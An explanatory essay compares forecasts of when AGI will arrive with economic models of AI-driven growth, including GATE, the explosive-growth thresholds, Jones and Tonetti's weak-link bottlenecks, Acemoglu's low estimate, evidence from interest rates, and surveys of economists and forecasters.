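80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and found that all five had shortened their estimates in recent years. Revisions that all go the same way suggest that the earlier forecasts put AGI too far in the future. They do not show that the current forecasts are right, and 80,000 Hours considers none of the forecasts especially reliable.

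### Models of the loop between AI and output

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the part that the earlier models left out. It follows money from investment in AI through to output and back again:

1. The economy spends part of its output on chips, data centres and research. This adds to "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Developers use some of the effective compute to train AI systems and the rest to run them. Training determines which tasks AI can do, and running the systems determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
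3. Digital workers, people and ordinary machines together produce the economy's output.
4. Higher output pays for more investment in AI.

GATE's users set its inputs, including how much effective compute it takes to automate every task. That number is the most uncertain input, and GATE cannot produce a date without it. Cotra also had to supply the most uncertain number in her forecast.

The standard version also assumes that a benevolent planner, who knows how AI will develop, chooses the investment that is best for consumers over the long run. Real investors don't know whether a data centre will pay off, so they would probably build more slowly. Epoch offers an optional extension for this kind of uncertainty. Other simplifications have less obvious effects, because GATE leaves out shortages of training data and the appearance of new tasks for people, both of which could slow growth, but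 also all productivity gains unrelated to AI.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines the threshold at which such a loop becomes explosive. The model contains several research sectors, such as software and computer hardware, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

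A simple example shows why the threshold is sharp. Suppose that 1 per cent more output pays for enough AI labour and research to raise output by another 0.5 per cent, which in turn adds 0.25 per cent, and so on. The gains total 2 per cent. If each round added 90 per cent as much as the one before, they would total 10 per cent, and if each added as much as the one before, the total would grow without limit.

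Whether the economy is past the threshold depends on labour's current share of income, how fast returns diminish in each research sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on their results, Davidson and colleagues report that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough to cross it, and that automating 8 per cent would double the long-run growth rate. Automation matters most in hardware research, where automating a task does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

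Davidson and colleagues point out that if the feedback only just crosses the threshold for an explosion, output could still take "many decades" to approach infinity. For a single self-reinforcing quantity, the time remaining is 1/((n − 1)g), where n is the feedback exponent and g is the current growth rate. At 3 per cent growth a year, that is 667 years if n is 1.05 and 67 years if n is 1.5.

Their most dramatic result, a singularity within six years, comes from a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. The simulation is an illustration and, like the calculation behind the 13 per cent figure, it assumes that no task is a bottleneck. In both, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so a firm can always make up for a shortage of one task with enough of the others.

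### How one slow task limits growth

The result changes if tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Take an economy with ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Output is then:

Y = 10/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

Here x₁ to x₁₀ are the amounts of each task that the economy completes, and each starts at 1. Machines take over nine of the tasks and every year double the amount they complete. People keep doing the tenth and improve at it by 1 per cent a year.

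| Year | Each automated task | Human task | Total output | Growth in that year | Share of spending on the human task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.01 | 1.8 | 82% | 18% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.03 | 4.8 | 54% | 46% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.05 | 8.1 | 24% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.10 | 10.9 | 2% | 99% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.22 | 12.2 | 1% | 100% |

For a few years this economy easily passes Davidson's threshold. By year 10 it is growing more slowly than today's world economy, even though the automated 90 per cent of its tasks are improving a hundred times as fast as the rest. More output from the automated tasks would barely help, because people already have far more of it than they can use.

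The example keeps the number of people on each task fixed. If every task had started with the same number of workers, and everyone displaced moved to the tenth task, total output could rise by up to another factor of ten. Growth would still settle at 1 per cent, so a single slow task rules out a permanent explosion in growth but not a transformation of living standards.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links" and have built the most detailed growth model around them. They derive a formula for what happens if some tasks become infinitely productive and everything else stays the same. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs and σ is the elasticity between tasks, output rises by a factor of:

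(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (a third of output) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% of output | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. At that value, unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. At 0.75 output would more than triple, and at 1 the gain would be infinite. The forecast therefore depends as much on σ as on what AI can do. Estimates of σ from past data, like Nordhaus's tests, may not hold once machines can perform whole jobs.

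History nevertheless gives some reason to think that σ is below 1. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In a talk on the same material, Jones showed that computing's share of American output has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 per cent since the 1980s. A phone now contains about 100 million times as many transistors as a device of the early 1970s, but prices fell about as fast as quantities rose.

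Jones and Tonetti's own figures also count against the 13 per cent threshold. They estimate that machines performed a third of all tasks in the American private sector in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. With an elasticity of 1 and tasks of equal weight, capital's share of income would have risen as much as the share of automated tasks, but it rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. Automation also advanced by far more than 13 percentage points without explosive growth.

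However, their estimates of past automation are fragile. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound for how much faster machines improve than workers would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

### A slow case and a fast case

Jones and Tonetti project the future with a model in which automation helps produce ideas, and ideas lead to more automation. In their slow scenario, AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector since 1950. In their fast scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

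| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | Slightly above 2% | 9.6% |
| Later course | 2.5% by 2075 | Infinite income before 2060 |

In the slow case, people in 2060 are only 13 per cent richer than they would have been with constant growth. In the fast case, income becomes infinite only if machines take over every essential task. If people always had to do 3 per cent of the tasks, growth would rise for some decades and then fall towards about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which workers themselves improve.

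It would be hard to tell from economic data which future lies ahead. In the slow case, a future in which AI eventually automates everything looks the same for the first 75 years as one in which it never does.

These numbers are provisional, and by May 2026 Jones was showing revised simulations in which growth in the fast case reaches 13 per cent in 2040. The fast case also begins with growth of 4.2 per cent in 2020, but apart from the rebound after the pandemic, American income per person has not grown nearly that fast since. To match actual growth, the whole curve would have to start later, which would also delay the date at which income becomes infinite.

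Critics think even the fast case is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint. It contrasts AI researchers' expectations with a projection that output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040, but that figure comes from the slow case. In the fast case, income per person in 2040 is 2.4 times what it would otherwise have been.

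Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter but argue that the set of human tasks does not stay fixed. In the worked example, growth collapses because the tenth task is never automated. If AI took it over in year 5, nothing would hold growth down. They show that explosive growth remains possible if AI automates new tasks quickly enough to offset the drag from the remaining ones. The dispute is therefore mostly about how quickly AI can take over the last few tasks, such as rewiring an old building or calming a confused patient at night, which cannot be determined from either model.

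### Low estimates for the next decade

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His calculation multiplies three numbers. About 20 per cent of tasks in the American economy were exposed to AI, firms would find it profitable to automate about 23 per cent of those within ten years, and doing so would cut their costs by about 14.4 per cent:

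0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Total productivity would therefore rise by about 0.66 per cent over a decade, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) quotes the annual figure as the most sceptical view in the field. It also reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, using different assumptions about adoption and which tasks are worth automating.

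Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI systems of 2023 and 2024, so his estimate is of little use for predicting the effects of much more capable systems. But even with larger inputs, his method does not produce explosive growth. If firms automated half of all tasks and cut the cost of each by 30 per cent, productivity would rise by 15 per cent in ten years, or about 1.4 per cent a year. Explosive growth requires a feedback loop, and his method has none because it estimates the gain from adopting a given technology once. It is therefore a reasonable guide to the next few years only if AI does not speed up research.

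Measures of output may also miss some of the benefits. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) predicts that the effects on total growth will look modest for years, but suggests that AI could help researchers progress faster against diseases such as cancer. A cure could transform people's lives without bringing growth close to any of the thresholds.

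### What interest rates imply

Another argument for later dates relies on financial markets. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term real interest rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon, because people have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to be killed by AI. Real rates were low by historical standards, so they inferred that markets expected neither outcome within the next few decades. The Stanford tracker also includes interest rates because people who expect to be much richer save less.

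The size of the effect on interest rates depends on how confident investors are. A standard model assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption. In that model, if investors are certain that growth will stay at 2 per cent for eight years and then jump to 30 per cent for two, the ten-year real rate is almost 5 percentage points higher than it would be without the jump. If they give the jump a 10 per cent chance, the rate is only about 0.4 points higher. Government borrowing or a change in monetary policy could easily hide a difference that small.

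Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not firmly expect explosive growth within ten years, but only weak evidence about whether they think it possible. Investors could also be wrong. AI might even push rates down, because workers who fear that machines will make their labour worthless have a strong reason to save and buy assets while they still earn wages, and more saving lowers interest rates.

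Halperin later co-authored the 2026 model of feedback between research sectors. That model describes what could happen, so it is compatible with the earlier argument about what investors expect. In July 2026, the Stanford tracker found a mild signal in the ten-year real rate, which suggests that markets have moved slightly since 2023.

### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2 per cent in the medium run. Most economists expected no major departure from recent trends, for reasons including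 slow adoption, demographic pressures, government policy and possible shortages of infrastructure.

The respondents also made forecasts for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability. It outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, compresses years of research into months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. Even then, economists forecast annual growth of only 3.5 per cent by 2050, a rate at which output would double every 20 years instead of every 28.

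Slow adoption could explain part of this, since electricity and computers both took about 50 years to change the economy. But for the forecast to be right, obstacles would have to hold down growth for two decades after machines overtake people at most work, even though such machines could help remove those obstacles. The medians also don't show how unsure the economists were, with answers varying widely under the rapid scenario.

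Few of the economists doubted that AI would advance. On average, they gave a 61 per cent chance to the moderate or rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues calculated that the disagreement about growth came mostly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from beliefs about how soon it will arrive. Better measurements of AI's abilities would therefore leave most of the dispute unresolved.

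Forecasts of AGI concern only abilities. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported median dates of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from superforecasters. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question also depended on whether most panellists would agree that such AI exists.

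Both dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance. That condition matters. If half of the 80 per cent falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is about 40 per cent, and the date by which AGI becomes more likely than not is some years later. (Combining medians in this way is only approximate.)

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, gives much earlier dates. In late July 2026 its forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI in October 2032. The tests for the weaker criterion include a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger criterion adds a long Turing test and assembling a model car from instructions.

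Metaculus's later date and the expert panel's date are 18 years apart, but they are for different events. A system could pass every test on Metaculus's list and still be worse than a good lawyer, architect or editor. The two groups of forecasters also differ, and no published comparison separates the effect of the forecasters from the effect of the criteria.

### From a capability date to an output date

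The table below arranges the dates by what is supposed to happen on them.

| Criterion | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes a fixed set of tests | Metaculus, July 2026 | 2028 (weaker set), 2032 (stronger set) |
| Developers can train transformative AI | Epoch's Direct Approach | 2036 |
| Developers can train transformative AI | Cotra, revised in 2022 | About 2040 |
| AI outperforms top professionals in all non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if before 2100 |
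| Growth of 30% a year | Bayesian Investor | By 2040 |
| Growth of 3.5% a year | Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid scenario | 2050 |
| Infinite income | Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Before 2060 |
| Growth of 2.5% a year | Jones and Tonetti, slow case | 2075 |

Forecasters who expect AGI in the early 2030s and economists who expect ordinary growth in 2050 can both be right, because the forecasters are dating what AI will be able to do, while the economists are predicting its effect on the economy. Firms need time to reorganise their work around a new technology. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading from city to city more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a desert race in 2005.

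Suppose that AGI arrives in 2032, as forecast on Metaculus, when the world economy is growing at 3 per cent a year. If the growth rate then doubled every five years, it would reach 30 per cent in about 2049. If it doubled every two years, it would do so in about 2039. We cannot tell from a forecast of AGI which doubling time is closer to the truth.

Physical capital adds another delay. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy starts with capital worth two and a half years of output, invests 20 per cent of its output and loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year. Capital then grows by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. For capital to grow by 30 per cent a year at the same ratio of capital to output, the economy would have to invest 2.5 × 0.35, or about 88 per cent of its output, which would leave about 12 per cent for consumption.

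Explosive growth is possible only if machines become much more productive for their cost. Even if the economy invested 40 per cent of output, each dollar of capital would have to produce more than twice as much as it does today. Robots that build factories and other robots might achieve this, but software running in existing data centres could not do it alone. A forecast of 30 per cent growth therefore depends partly on progress in robotics, construction and energy, which tests of programming and mathematics do not measure.

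The output date may also never come. If the law requires a human judge, or patients insist on a human nurse, people will keep some tasks that machines could do. Those tasks could limit growth as the tenth task does in the worked example. AI could then meet the strictest definition of AGI while growth stayed well below 30 per cent.

Economic transformation could also come before AGI. AI that could run laboratories, design chips and control robots might push annual growth past 30 per cent, enough to double the world economy every two and a half years, while still writing worse novels than the best authors. The experts on the institute's panel would then have to say that AGI had not arrived.
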